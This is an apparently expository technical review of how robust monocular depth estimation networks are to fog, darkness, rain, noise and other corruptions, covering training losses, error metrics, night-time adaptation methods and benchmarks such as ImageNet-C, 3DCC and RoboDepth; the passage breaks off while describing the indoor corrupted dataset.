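# Robustness of monocular depth estimation to image corruptions and unfamiliar conditions

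## How depth is estimated from one image and how errors are measured

Monocular depth estimation predicts how far away the scene is at every pixel of a single camera image. The output is a depth map, an image of the same shape in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Stereo cameras and lidar (a scanner that times laser pulses) measure depth more directly, but they add hardware and cost, while most robots, phones and new cars already have a plain camera. Neural networks now make these predictions, and good ones are accurate on clear images that resemble their training data. In this field, robustness means how much of that accuracy remains when fog, darkness, blur, sensor noise or heavy compression degrades the image, or when the scene is unlike anything in the training data.

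### Why one image does not settle the depth

A point X metres to the side of a camera and Z metres ahead of it appears on the sensor at position f·X/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves this position unchanged. A room and a perfect dollhouse copy of it can therefore produce identical photographs, and infinitely many scenes fit any one image.

In *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) were the first to apply a convolutional network to the task. When they corrected only the average log depth of each prediction on indoor scenes, their network's error fell from 0.28 to 0.22, so about a fifth of the error was in overall scale. The lens adds a further ambiguity. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), shows that two cameras with different fields of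 view, standing in different places, can take nearly the same picture of a room at different depths.

### The cues a network can use

Real scenes are far from arbitrary, which is why the task is possible at all. Roads are mostly flat, cars are mostly of similar size, and a camera bolted to a roof stays at one height. Two cues turn such regularities into a distance by simple geometry:

- From object size: Z = f·H/h, where H is the object's real height and h its height in the image. This requires knowing what the object is.
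- From position on the ground: Z = f·Y/y, where Y is the camera's height above the road and y is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground. This works for any object, but only on flat ground and with a known camera angle.

If a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and sits 1.6 m above the road, a car whose tyres meet the road 28 pixels below the horizon is 40 m away. At 50 m, the tyres would be 22.4 pixels below the horizon, a difference of only 5.6 pixels.

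Other cues mostly indicate which objects are nearer or how surfaces slope. Parallel lines converge and texture grows finer with distance, shading shows how a surface tilts, and near objects cover far ones. Very distant things also look pale and bluish, and fog makes nearby things look similar.

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which cues four published networks rely on. They cut cars out of driving images and pasted them into others, changing the car's size, its position on the road, or both. All four networks still estimated distance roughly correctly when only the position changed, but none predicted any change in distance when only the size changed. Estimating distance from a car's position on the road requires knowing the camera's angle, and the networks corrected only partly for changes in that angle. In the depth maps of MonoDepth,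 one of the four, the horizon moved 0.60 pixels for every pixel the true horizon moved.

MonoDepth also failed to detect a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road, and showed flat road surface in their place. In an earlier version of the paper, van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow under each, and the objects appeared in the depth map. Removing colour from the images barely changed the mean relative error (from 0.124 to 0.130), but replacing every object with the flat average colour of its class raised it to 0.244. MonoDepth seems to rely heavily on the contrast between an object and the road beneath it, which fog and darkness reduce.

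Newer models depend less on ground position. A 2023 blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the tests on DPT, a transformer with much more varied training data. Ground position still mattered, but object size also helped, and the fridge appeared in the depth map even without its shadow. DPT differs from MonoDepth in both architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot show which caused the change.

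Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, trained small classifiers and regressors on the frozen features of 20 vision models, with one test for each of six depth cues. Depth Anything V2, a general-purpose depth model, ranked first on average. Models pre-trained on single images were weak at texture gradient, that is, at telling which patch of a textured surface is nearer. Tests like these show that a model's features contain the information, but not that the model uses it to predict depth.

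*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed that question more directly by splitting the features of DINOv2, an image network that many recent depth models build on, into 32,000 recurring patterns. The patterns that mattered for reading out depth fell into three families: perspective lines, shadows and changes of texture. This is slightly at odds with DINOv2's poor texture score in *DepthCues*, though responding to a change of texture is easier than ordering two patches by distance.

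### Training with measured depth and without it

In supervised training, a loss function compares the predicted depth map with a lidar or depth-camera measurement wherever one exists, and training adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The simplest loss is the average absolute difference. Eigen and colleagues instead worked with dᵢ, the log of the predicted depth minus the log of the true depth at pixel i:

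L = (1/n)·Σdᵢ² − (λ/n²)·(Σdᵢ)²

The first term is ordinary squared error. The second reduces the penalty when the errors all point the same way, as they do when a network gets the shape of the scene right and only its scale wrong. They set λ to 0.5, halfway between penalizing a scale error in full and ignoring it.

Measured depth is expensive to collect, and self-supervised training does without it. It needs only video or stereo pairs. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, describe Monodepth2, which became a common baseline. One network predicts the depth of a video frame I. A second network predicts how the camera moved between I and a neighbouring frame. Together, depth and motion determine where each point seen in I should appear in the neighbour, so the training program can fetch the colours from there and rebuild I out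 of the other frame. Call the rebuilt image Î. If depth and motion are right, Î should match I, and the photometric error measures the mismatch:

pe(I, Î) = 0.85·(1 − SSIM(I, Î))/2 + 0.15·|I − Î|

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical patches. The last term is the plain difference in colour. The full training loss is

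L = μ·min pe(I, Î) + 0.001·S, with S = |∂ₓd|·exp(−|∂ₓI|) + |∂ᵧd|·exp(−|∂ᵧI|)

The minimum runs over the previous and next frames because a point hidden in one is often visible in the other. The switch μ is 1 for most pixels and 0 where the unaltered neighbouring frame matches I at least as well as the rebuilt one. That happens when the camera stands still or when a car ahead moves at the same speed as the camera. Without the switch, the car's pixels would train the network to predict that the car is infinitely far away. The smoothness term S penalises jumps in d, the predicted inverse depth (divided by its mean), but less strongly where the image has an edge.

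This training method assumes that the camera moves, the scene holds still, and a surface looks equally bright from both viewpoints. Godard and colleagues report failures on reflective and colour-saturated regions, where the last assumption is false. After training, the depth network works from a single image.

### Metric and relative depth

A network that learns only from video learns depth only up to an unknown scale factor, because doubling both every depth and the distance the camera travels leaves the rebuilt image Î unchanged. Stereo pairs avoid this problem because the distance between the two cameras is known.

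Metric depth is depth in metres. Relative depth is depth up to an unknown scale and often an unknown shift. The shift is unknown when models are trained on stereo material with missing calibration, such as 3D films. In *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019) mixed these films with other datasets to train a model now known as MiDaS. Models of this kind predict inverse depth, which is larger for nearer objects.

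To score a relative prediction, evaluators first fit it to the ground truth, the reference depth that counts as correct. For each image they find the scale s and shift t that minimise

Σ(s·dᵢ + t − gᵢ)²

where d is the prediction and g the true inverse depth. Suppose three points lie at 10, 20 and 40 m, so that their true inverse depths are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and the model outputs 9, 5 and 3. The best fit is s = 0.0125 and t = −0.0125, which turns the outputs into exactly 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The prediction counts as perfect, although nothing in it said "metres". For Monodepth2 trained on video alone, a simpler correction suffices: the evaluator multiplies each depth map by the ratio of the true median depth to the predicted one.

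The correction is fair to models that aren't designed to predict depth in metres, but it relies on the ground truth. If fog led a network to place the whole scene 25% too far away, per-image median scaling would remove the error completely and the score would not change. A vehicle on the road has no ground truth for this correction, so an aligned score under corruption can overstate the accuracy of the depth the vehicle would get.

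### KITTI and NYU Depth V2

Two datasets supply most of the clean test images. Andreas Geiger, Philip Lenz and Raquel Urtasun introduced KITTI in 2012, a set of street scenes recorded from a car carrying cameras and a rotating lidar. Eigen and colleagues divided 56 of its scenes equally between training and testing, and researchers still use this "Eigen split". NYU Depth V2 covers 464 indoor scenes filmed with a Microsoft Kinect depth camera. Evaluators commonly cap depth at 80 m on KITTI and 10 m on NYU.

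The ground truth is also flawed. A single KITTI lidar scan covers only 4 to 5% of the pixels. *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* (2017) combined 11 scans and discarded points that disagreed with a stereo reconstruction, which gave about 16% coverage over some 93,000 frames. On cars, only 84.3% of the raw lidar points fell within a factor of 1.25 of hand-cleaned depth maps, compared with 98.6% after this processing. Many older KITTI scores, including the main Monodepth2 results, use the raw scans. Indoors, the Kinect leaves gaps at windows and shiny surfaces.

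### Scoring a prediction

Three measures recur, each computed over the pixels that have ground truth:

- Abs Rel is the mean of |true − predicted| / true. Lower is better.
- δ1 is the share of pixels where the larger of predicted/true and true/predicted is below 1.25. Higher is better.
- RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the mean of (true − predicted)², in metres. Lower is better.

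Consider a car 40 m away that a network places at 50 m, alongside three other cases.

| True depth | Predicted | Abs Rel | Ratio | Counts towards δ1? | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 50 m | 0.25 | 1.25 | No, exactly on the limit | 10 m |
| 40 m | 45 m | 0.125 | 1.125 | Yes | 5 m |
| 40 m | 32 m | 0.20 | 1.25 | No, exactly on the limit | 8 m |
| 8 m | 10 m | 0.25 | 1.25 | No, exactly on the limit | 2 m |

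Abs Rel is the same for the first and last rows, but RMSE is five times larger for the distant car, so distant pixels tend to dominate RMSE. None of the three measures gives extra weight to overestimating the distance to an obstacle, which is the error that matters most to a driver.

These metrics are also averages over pixels. With the camera from the earlier example, a car 1.5 m tall and 1.8 m wide at 40 m fills about 830 pixels, under 0.2% of a KITTI image. If the network misplaced that car by 10 m and got everything else right, Abs Rel for the image would be roughly 0.0004 (assuming ground truth at every pixel). For comparison, Godard and colleagues list an Abs Rel on KITTI of 0.203 for the 2014 network of Eigen and colleagues and 0.115 for Monodepth2. Monodepth2 also had a δ1 of 0.877 and an RMSE of 4.86 m.

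### Corruption, wider shift and attack

Common corruptions are one way an image can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. They are unintended degradations, such as fog, blur, noise and compression, that leave the scene's true depth unchanged. A researcher can therefore add artificial fog to a KITTI image and reuse the original ground truth instead of measuring depth again. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) built its benchmark this way, using KITTI and NYU Depth V2 as the source of clean images. For some of its 18 corruptions, the original depth map is only approximately correct. Elastic transformation, for instance, bends the image slightly, so the depth map no longer matches it pixel for pixel.

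A wider shift changes the scene, the camera or the place, as with a new city, a lower mounting point, a different lens, or an office instead of a road. The true depth also changes, so testers need new measurements. Monodepth2, trained on KITTI, scored an Abs Rel of 0.322 on Make3D, a separate outdoor dataset. That is nearly three times its KITTI error, though Godard and colleagues warn that Make3D's images and depths are poorly aligned. Real bad weather often both degrades the image and changes the scene, since a car that drives the same street again on a rainy night meets different traffic.

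In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately designs a pattern, such as a printed patch, to make the predicted depth as wrong as possible. Tests with such patches measure the worst errors an opponent can cause, whereas corruption tests measure the errors from ordinary image degradation caused by weather, cameras and data links.

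## Why night and rain defeated the first self-supervised models, up to 2022

KITTI contains only daytime driving, and by 2019 self-supervised models such as Monodepth2 did well on it. Training them on night video, the obvious way to make them work at night, often made them worse. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (Gasperini, Morbitzer et al., 2023) measured the effect on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short driving clips from Boston and Singapore. Monodepth2 trained only on clear days had an Abs Rel of 0.28 on night images and 0.17 in daytime rain. Training it on clear, night and rainy images together raised these errors to 2.33 and 0.41.

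### How bad light teaches the wrong depth

The photometric loss favours the correct depth only if each surface looks the same in neighbouring frames. *Dusk Till Dawn* (2024) points out that this requires a still scene, matt surfaces, constant lighting and images free of noise. By day the sun lights everything, so the lighting barely changes between frames (Zhao, Tang and Sun, *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation in Highly Complex Environments*, 2021). At night there are many lamps, and some flicker or move.

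A flickering lamp can make the training loss favour the wrong depth. Suppose a point on a wall is 15 m ahead of a car and 140 pixels from the spot in the image towards which the car is driving. If the car moves 1 m between frames, the point shifts outward by 140·1/(15 − 1) = 10 pixels. If the wall gets brighter by 2 grey levels per pixel in the outward direction, and the lamp brightens the whole wall by 6 levels in the second frame, the pixel that best matches the original brightness is 3 pixels short of the right one. The resulting shift of 7 pixels corresponds to a depth of 21 m, so the loss rewards the network for placing the wall 6 m too far away. Had the lamp dimmed by 6 levels, the best match would have been at about 12 m. The SSIM term does not help, because a smooth gradient has the same pattern at every offset.

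A car's headlights cause a different error. The pool of light on the road moves with the camera, so it stays in the same place in the image, as does a raindrop stuck to the lens. When the camera moves straight ahead, objects away from the centre of the image stay in place only if they are very distant, so the loss pushes the network towards a very large depth. Monodepth2's switch μ discards some of these pixels, but it keeps those where the road's texture moves while the light on it stays still.

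Darkness removes the texture that the loss uses for matching. *Regularizing Nighttime Weirdness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that a network can rebuild a black patch from almost any nearby black pixels, so a wrong depth doesn't increase the loss. The resulting depth maps have large holes where the predicted depth is huge, while changing light makes other areas uneven. Sensor noise adds to the mismatch because it differs from frame to frame. *STEPS* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) notes that brightening the images amplifies this noise.

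A wet road acts as a mirror. Suppose a street lamp hangs 5 m above the road, 30 m ahead of a camera mounted at 1.6 m. Its reflection appears on the asphalt about 7 m ahead, but as the car moves, the reflection shifts in the image as a lamp 5 m below the road and 30 m ahead would. The loss is therefore lower when the model predicts a hole in the road, with a depth of 30 m where the surface is 7 m away.

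Supervised training avoids the photometric loss, but rain introduces errors into the lidar measurements it relies on. Gasperini and colleagues show that wet surfaces send lidar pulses back along indirect paths and that some returns spread out too far. A network trained on those measurements learns to reproduce the errors.

### What goes wrong at test time

A model trained only on clear days never learns from these false matches, but it still has to estimate depth from night images. Darkness and glare hide the edge between an obstacle and the road, which MonoDepth relied on as a cue. Reflections on a wet road show upside-down lamps and cars where dry-weather training images showed only asphalt, and they can look like openings in the road.

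In fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. If visibility is 100 m, a car at 40 m keeps about 30% of its contrast, and one at 80 m about 9%. Nearby objects therefore stay visible longest, while fog first hides the distant objects that a fast car needs to detect early.

Wang and colleagues compared day-trained and night-trained versions of Monodepth2 on night images from Oxford RobotCar, a dataset of repeated drives over a year along one route through central Oxford. The day-trained model produced blurry depth maps without holes, while the night-trained model produced more detailed maps with big holes. The night-trained model had the worse Abs Rel (0.400 against 0.321) but a much better δ1 (0.744 against 0.445). It had evidently learned something useful about most of the image from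 night video, but the huge errors in the holes raised its average error.

### Borrowing from daylight

Three of the early remedies reused what a network had learned from daytime images. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation for Night-time Images using Adversarial Domain Feature Adaptation* (Vankadari, Garg and colleagues, 2020) uses no photometric loss on night images. Its method, ADFA, starts from a Monodepth2 model trained on daytime images, in which an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder turns the features into depth. ADFA keeps the decoder and trains a new encoder for night images. A discriminator network learns to tell night features from day features, while the new encoder learns to produce night features that the discriminator can't tell from day features.

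ADFA was trained on night images that had no daytime counterparts, so there was no way to check during training that a particular feature represented the right depth. The method relies on night streets having similar shapes in similar places to day streets. On 498 RobotCar night images, its absolute relative error (Abs Rel) was 0.201, compared with 0.611 for Monodepth2 trained on day images and 0.292 for Monodepth2 trained on night images. It still failed on very dark areas, glare, blur and thin poles.

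Zhao and colleagues generated the missing night counterparts from day images with CycleGAN, a network that learns to restyle images from two unmatched collections. The objects should stay where they were, so the day model's depth map for the original can serve as a pseudo-label for the night copy. Their method, ITDFA, trains a night encoder to reproduce both the day features and the day depth. CycleGAN sometimes changes the geometry, which makes the pseudo-label wrong, so ITDFA also translates each image back and gives less weight to images that come back damaged. On 500 RobotCar night images, its Abs Rel was 0.147, against 0.424 for the day-trained model.

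*Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation for All Day Images using Domain Separation* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduced ADDS-DepthNet, which also trains on CycleGAN pairs but aims to work both by day and at night. One encoder extracts what the day and night versions of a scene share, such as texture and shape. Two more encoders extract what is specific to day or to night, mainly the lighting. Training penalises any overlap between the shared and specific features, and requires the two together to be enough to reconstruct the image. The network estimates depth from the shared features alone.

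The method had an Abs Rel of 0.233 on 411 night images, against 0.477 for day-trained Monodepth2, and was also slightly better on daytime images (0.109 against 0.117). It assumes that lighting can be separated from whatever indicates depth. This is not quite true, because the shadow under a car is an effect of lighting, and MonoDepth used such shadows to detect objects.

A simpler alternative is to translate each night image into a day image and run the day model on the result. Vankadari and colleagues got an Abs Rel of 0.650 this way, worse than without translation, while Liu and colleagues got 0.246, almost as good as their own method. Both used CycleGAN and Monodepth2 on RobotCar, so the approach seems to depend heavily on how well the particular trained translator works.

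### Repairing the training signal

The other three methods kept learning from real night video and tried to make the signal more reliable. Spencer, Bowden and Hadfield (2020), in *DeFeat-Net*, matched frames on learned features as well as on colour. The predicted depth and camera motion indicate which pixels in two frames show the same point. For each pair of pixels, let d be the distance between their feature vectors. The feature network then minimises

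- ½·d² if the pixels show the same point, and
- ½·max(0, m − d)² if they do not, where m is a fixed margin.

This loss pulls matching features together and pushes others at least m apart. The rebuilt frame must then match the real one in these features as well as in colour. The scheme is circular because the matches come from the depth network that the features are meant to improve, so it assumes that colour matching alone gives a good enough start.

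Spencer and colleagues trained on RobotCar Seasons, a selection covering varied weather, and tested on 12,000 RobotCar images, half of them from night drives. Their network's Abs Rel at night was 0.335, against 0.367 for Monodepth2 trained on the same data. Without feature learning, their network scored 0.748. Because that is far worse than plain Monodepth2, the comparison with Monodepth2 is the fairer measure of what the features add.

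Wang and colleagues had more success with RNW, which adds a prior on what depth maps of roads look like. A discriminator compares the night model's depth maps with a day model's maps of other scenes, and training penalises the night model when the two are easy to tell apart. The discriminator also receives each pixel's position, because the lower part of a driving image usually shows nearby road and the upper part shows things farther away. RNW also brightens neighbouring frames with the same brightness curve, so that they stay comparable, and masks out more of the textureless pixels.

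On 411 RobotCar night images, RNW reduced Monodepth2's Abs Rel from 0.400 to 0.121. Nearly all of this improvement came from the prior, which reduced the error to 0.126 when added alone. With the prior as the only training loss, however, the error was 0.501, because the usual layout of roads is not enough to determine the depth of a particular one. RNW assumes that night scenes have the same range of layouts as day scenes, and its prior would penalise a correct but unusual depth map, such as one with a fallen tree across the road. *DASP* (2025) still trains a night model against a day model's depth maps.

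STEPS, from early 2023, keeps RNW's prior and trains an image enhancer together with the depth network. The enhancer estimates how strongly each pixel is lit and divides the image by that estimate. Zheng and colleagues also use the estimate to identify where the photometric loss is unreliable. Moderately lit pixels get full weight in the loss, and the weight falls off smoothly towards very dark and overexposed pixels. A denoiser then cleans the brightened image. On nuScenes at night, training the enhancer and depth network separately gave an Abs Rel of 0.325. Joint training lowered it to 0.317, the weighting to 0.302 and the denoiser to 0.292. RNW scored 0.326 on the same test.

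### Why the scores do not rank the methods

Later methods have surpassed all six models. The table gives Abs Rel on RobotCar night images. The ADFA, ITDFA, ADDS-DepthNet and RNW scores are computed on points up to 40 m away, and the STEPS score on points up to 60 m away.

| Method | Night test images | Abs Rel | Monodepth2 trained by day | Monodepth2 trained at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFeat-Net | 6,000 | 0.335 | – | 0.367 (mixed conditions) |
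| ADFA | 498 | 0.201 | 0.611 | 0.292 |
| ITDFA | 500 | 0.147 | 0.424 | 0.248 |
| ADDS-DepthNet | 411 | 0.233 | 0.477 | 0.661 |
| RNW | 411 | 0.121 | 0.321 | 0.400 |
| STEPS | – | 0.170 | – | 0.580 |

In the Monodepth2 columns, the day-trained error ranges from 0.321 to 0.611, although the network and the city are the same. Whether training by day or at night works better also varies between papers. Differences in test images probably explain much of this. RobotCar's ground truth merges many lidar scans, which puts moving cars in the wrong place, so Wang and colleagues hand-picked scenes without moving objects, while Vankadari and colleagues sampled theirs at random. The comparison in *STEPS* lists DeFeat-Net, ADFA and ADDS-DepthNet beside its own result, but their Abs Rel values are the same as in the original papers, which used other test images.

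The tests were also narrow, because ADFA, ITDFA and RNW all trained and tested their night models on separate stretches of a single drive, recorded on the evening of 16 December 2014. Testing against sparse lidar may also understate the errors. Zheng and colleagues built a simulated night dataset with ground truth at every pixel, where STEPS had an Abs Rel of 1.121. When they kept only the points a lidar would have measured, the error fell to 0.941.

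The choice of baseline matters just as much. On nuScenes at night, Wang and colleagues reported an error of 0.315 for RNW, a specialised night method, against 1.185 for Monodepth2 trained on night video. Gasperini and colleagues later ran their own nuScenes test, in which Monodepth2 trained only on clear days had a lower error at night (0.283) than RNW (0.333).

### One condition at a time

*RoSAMDepth* (Gao, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes the early methods as each addressing a specific condition, usually night. None of the six papers reported a score in fog or snow.

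ITDFA came closest to handling both night and rain. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on 300 images from a rainy night, where day-trained Monodepth2 had an Abs Rel error of 0.430. An encoder adapted to rainy nights scored 0.164, and one adapted to ordinary nights did almost as well, at 0.168. However, a car using ITDFA has to switch encoders as conditions change, and Gasperini and colleagues note that the right choice is unclear at dusk or in light rain.

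RNW did much worse outside the night conditions it was designed for. In the nuScenes test by Gasperini and colleagues, its Abs Rel was 0.295 in daytime rain and 0.287 on clear days, compared with 0.173 and 0.137 for day-trained Monodepth2. Its earlier good results on dry nights in Oxford did not show this weakness.

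## How corruption test suites are built: from ImageNet-C to RoboDepth, 2018 to 2023

Nobody could rank the early night methods fairly, because each paper used its own test images. Researchers in image recognition had already avoided this problem by degrading the images of a standard test set with a fixed set of software operations and publishing the code, so that everyone could test on the same degraded images. The approach also works for depth estimation, because the degraded images keep their ground truth. Its weakness is realism, since the software only imitates weather and faulty cameras, sometimes crudely.

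### ImageNet-C and its first descendants

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which they replaced with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severity levels, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large object recognition dataset. The corruptions are forms of noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression, and they produce 75 degraded versions of each photograph.

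The ImageNet-C paper defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions it might meet, weighted by how often each one occurs. Those frequencies are hard to measure, and the benchmark's score weights all 15 corruptions equally. For each corruption, a tester adds up a model's error rates over the five severity levels and divides the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the most destructive corruptions from dominating the average.

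ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a lower mCE than AlexNet, at 76.7%, but it was also much more accurate on clean photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which first subtracts each model's clean error and so measures only the extra error that corruption causes. By this measure, robustness had slightly declined from AlexNet to ResNet. Separating robustness from accuracy was later a problem for depth benchmarks too.

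Hendrycks and Dietterich also discouraged training on the 15 corruptions, because they wanted to measure how models performed on types of damage absent from their training data. They supplied four extra corruptions for further experiments.

The ImageNet-C code expected square photographs, but driving images are wide. In 2019 Claudio Michaelis and colleagues, who were testing object detectors for driving, extended the code to images of any size and shape in a package called imagecorruptions. The developers relax the training rule slightly on the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, where they say that anyone who trains on the 15 corruptions should test on the other four.

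Kim, Ka and colleagues (2022) tested depth models this way in *Global-Local Path Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation with Vertical CutDepth*. They applied 16 corruptions at five intensities to the 654 test images of NYU Depth V2, and compared their own model, GLPDepth, with two earlier supervised models, BTS and AdaBins. The table gives Abs Rel for some of the conditions, averaged over the five intensities.

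| Test images | BTS | AdaBins | GLPDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.110 | 0.103 | 0.098 |
| Brightness | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| JPEG compression | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| Fog | 0.227 | 0.252 | 0.153 |
| Snow | 0.298 | 0.292 | 0.170 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.435 | 0.343 | 0.161 |

AdaBins, BTS and GLPDepth are within 0.012 of each other on clean images, but Gaussian noise widens the gap to 0.274. AdaBins is more accurate than BTS on clean images but less accurate in fog. Clean scores evidently don't predict performance on corrupted images well. GLPDepth differs from the other two in both its transformer encoder and its training, so the test can't show which of these made it more robust.

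The test was a small part of a paper about a new model. It covered three networks and produced no overall score. It also added fog and snow to images of bedrooms and kitchens, which is possible only because the software does not use the shape of the scene.

### Fog that thickens with distance and fog that does not

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, objected to exactly this. ImageNet-C blurs or fogs the whole image without regard to depth, whereas a real moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Their own suite, 3DCC, has 20 corruptions, most of which use a depth map or a full 3D model of the scene. For fog they use the standard scattering formula:

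I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

Here R(x) is the colour of pixel x in the clear image, A is the fog's colour, d(x) is the distance to the object and β sets the fog's density. The transmission t(x) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. As d grows, t falls towards zero and the pixel's colour approaches the fog's.

ImageNet-C draws fog with the diamond-square algorithm, a way of generating random cloud-like patterns. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the code. Its fog function receives an image and a severity level, but no depth map, and computes

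I(x) = (R(x) + c·P(x))·m/(m + c)

where P is the random pattern, with values from 0 to 1, and m is the brightest value in the clear image, usually 1. The constant c rises from 1.5 at the lowest severity to 3 at the highest. Distance appears nowhere in the formula, so every object keeps the same share m/(m + c) of its contrast. The next table compares this with the earlier example of real fog at a visibility of 100 m, for which β is about 0.03 per metre.

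| Distance of object | Contrast left in scattering fog | Flat fog, severity 1 | Flat fog, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 40% | 25% |
| 40 m | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| 80 m | 9% | 40% | 25% |

Compared with that real fog, the flat overlay is too thick over nearby objects and too thin over distant ones. At severity 5 it fogs the whole scene as if everything were 46 m away. Real fog also gives some information about depth even as it hides detail, because a paler car is usually farther away. In the overlay, paleness follows a random pattern unrelated to the scene. This would mislead a network that has learned to treat haze as a sign of distance, and a network trained on such overlays might learn to ignore a useful cue.

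None of RoboDepth's 18 corruptions depends on how far away objects are in the scene. Kong and colleagues took 15 of them, including fog, from imagecorruptions, which builds on the ImageNet-C functions. They took the other three, darkness, colour quantization and ISO noise, from 3DCC, where they are the only corruptions that use no 3D information.

Part of the reason may be that simulating how fog scatters light requires a distance for every pixel, and KITTI's lidar measures only a small share of them. Kar and colleagues had complete depth for their main images, about 16,000 from the indoor dataset Taskonomy. For datasets without depth, they used predictions from MiDaS. This is a little awkward in a test of depth models, because an error by MiDaS puts the wrong amount of fog on an object.

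3DCC also introduced a way to match its severity levels to those of ImageNet-C. For each corruption with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, Kar and colleagues adjusted the strength until the average SSIM between clean and corrupted images was the same in both suites at each level. SSIM measures how much an image has changed, not how much depth information it has lost, but matching it allows a fairer comparison than using two unrelated scales. They also rendered scenes from new viewpoints and with new occlusions. Other researchers developed this kind of test much further in 2025 and 2026.

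### RoboDepth's 18 corruptions

Kong and colleagues call RoboDepth the first systematically designed robustness suite for monocular depth estimation. The claim to be first depends on the word "systematically", because Kim and colleagues had run a similar test a year earlier. RoboDepth added outdoor scenes, common scores, a public toolkit and results for 42 models.

The table lists its corruptions in their three groups. The parameters come from YAMLE's copy of the ImageNet-C code for ordinary-sized images and use a brightness scale from 0 to 1 where relevant. The last column gives Monodepth2's error under each corruption, averaged over all five levels and expressed as DEE, RoboDepth's combined measure (explained below). Monodepth2's DEE on clean images is 0.119.

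| Corruption | What the software does | Lowest severity | Highest severity | Monodepth2 DEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weather and lighting** | | | | |
| Brightness | Adds to the brightness of every pixel | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.130 |
| Dark | Dims the image and adds sensor noise | – | – | 0.280 |
| Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern | c = 1.5 | c = 3 | 0.155 |
| Frost | Adds a photograph of ice crystals | 40% of its brightness | 75% | 0.277 |
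| Snow | Adds streaked flakes and mixes in a whitened copy | 20% whitened copy | 45% | 0.511 |
| Contrast | Pulls every pixel towards the image's average colour | Keeps 40% of contrast | Keeps 5% | 0.187 |
| **Sensor failure and movement** | | | | |
| Defocus blur | Averages each pixel over a disc | Radius 3 pixels | 10 pixels | 0.244 |
| Glass blur | Blurs the image and swaps nearby pixels | Up to 1 pixel apart | 4 pixels | 0.242 |
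| Motion blur | Smears the image along a line | Spread of 3 pixels | 15 pixels | 0.216 |
| Zoom blur | Averages copies enlarged by different amounts | Up to 10% | 30% | 0.201 |
| Elastic transformation | Stretches small regions | – | – | 0.129 |
| Colour quantization | Stores each colour with fewer bits | – | – | 0.193 |
| **Data and processing** | | | | |
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random value to each colour value | Standard deviation 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.384 |
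| Impulse noise | Sets random colour values to minimum or maximum | 3% of values | 27% | 0.389 |
| Shot noise | Imitates the counting of single photons | 60 photons for white | 3 photons | 0.340 |
| ISO noise | Adds photon and electronic noise | – | – | 0.388 |
| Pixelation | Shrinks the image and enlarges it again | To 60% of its width | 25% | 0.145 |
| JPEG compression | Saves the image at low quality | Quality 25 | Quality 7 | 0.196 |

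Some of these settings are extreme for a car's camera. On a scale of 256 grey levels, the strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 97, enough to turn many mid-grey pixels black or white. The strongest defocus blur spreads each pixel over a disc about 21 pixels across. In a full-size KITTI frame, a car 1.5 m tall and 40 m away is about 26 pixels tall, so the blur mixes most of it with the road and background.

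The error column doesn't show that snow is three times as dangerous as fog on a real road, because Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the strength of each corruption separately, for photographs of objects, and didn't match level 3 of snow to level 3 of fog. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) say that results are hard to compare across datasets partly because severity levels differ from tool to tool. Incompatible groupings are another reason. For example, RoboDepth counts contrast under weather and lighting, while ImageNet-C counts it as a digital effect, so an average for "weather" covers different things in the two suites.

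The choice of corruptions also affects the overall score. Four of the 18 are kinds of random noise, so noise makes up 22% of the average. None of the 18 is rain. The "dark" corruption is closer to an underexposed daytime photograph than to a night scene, because the sun's shadows remain and no headlights or street lamps appear. The suite omits most of the conditions that made early self-supervised models fail on real roads, such as moving pools of light and reflections on wet asphalt.

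### Three datasets from two test sets

The datasets come from simple multiplication. KITTI-C applies all 18 corruptions at five levels to the 697 test images of the Eigen split:

697 × 18 × 5 = 62,730 images

These are 640 pixels wide and 192 high, and a larger version serves models that need more detail. NYUDepth2-C starts from the 654 test images of NYU Depth V2. Kong and colleagues left out fog, frost and snow, which are rare indoors, and used four levels because they considered indoor conditions less variable:

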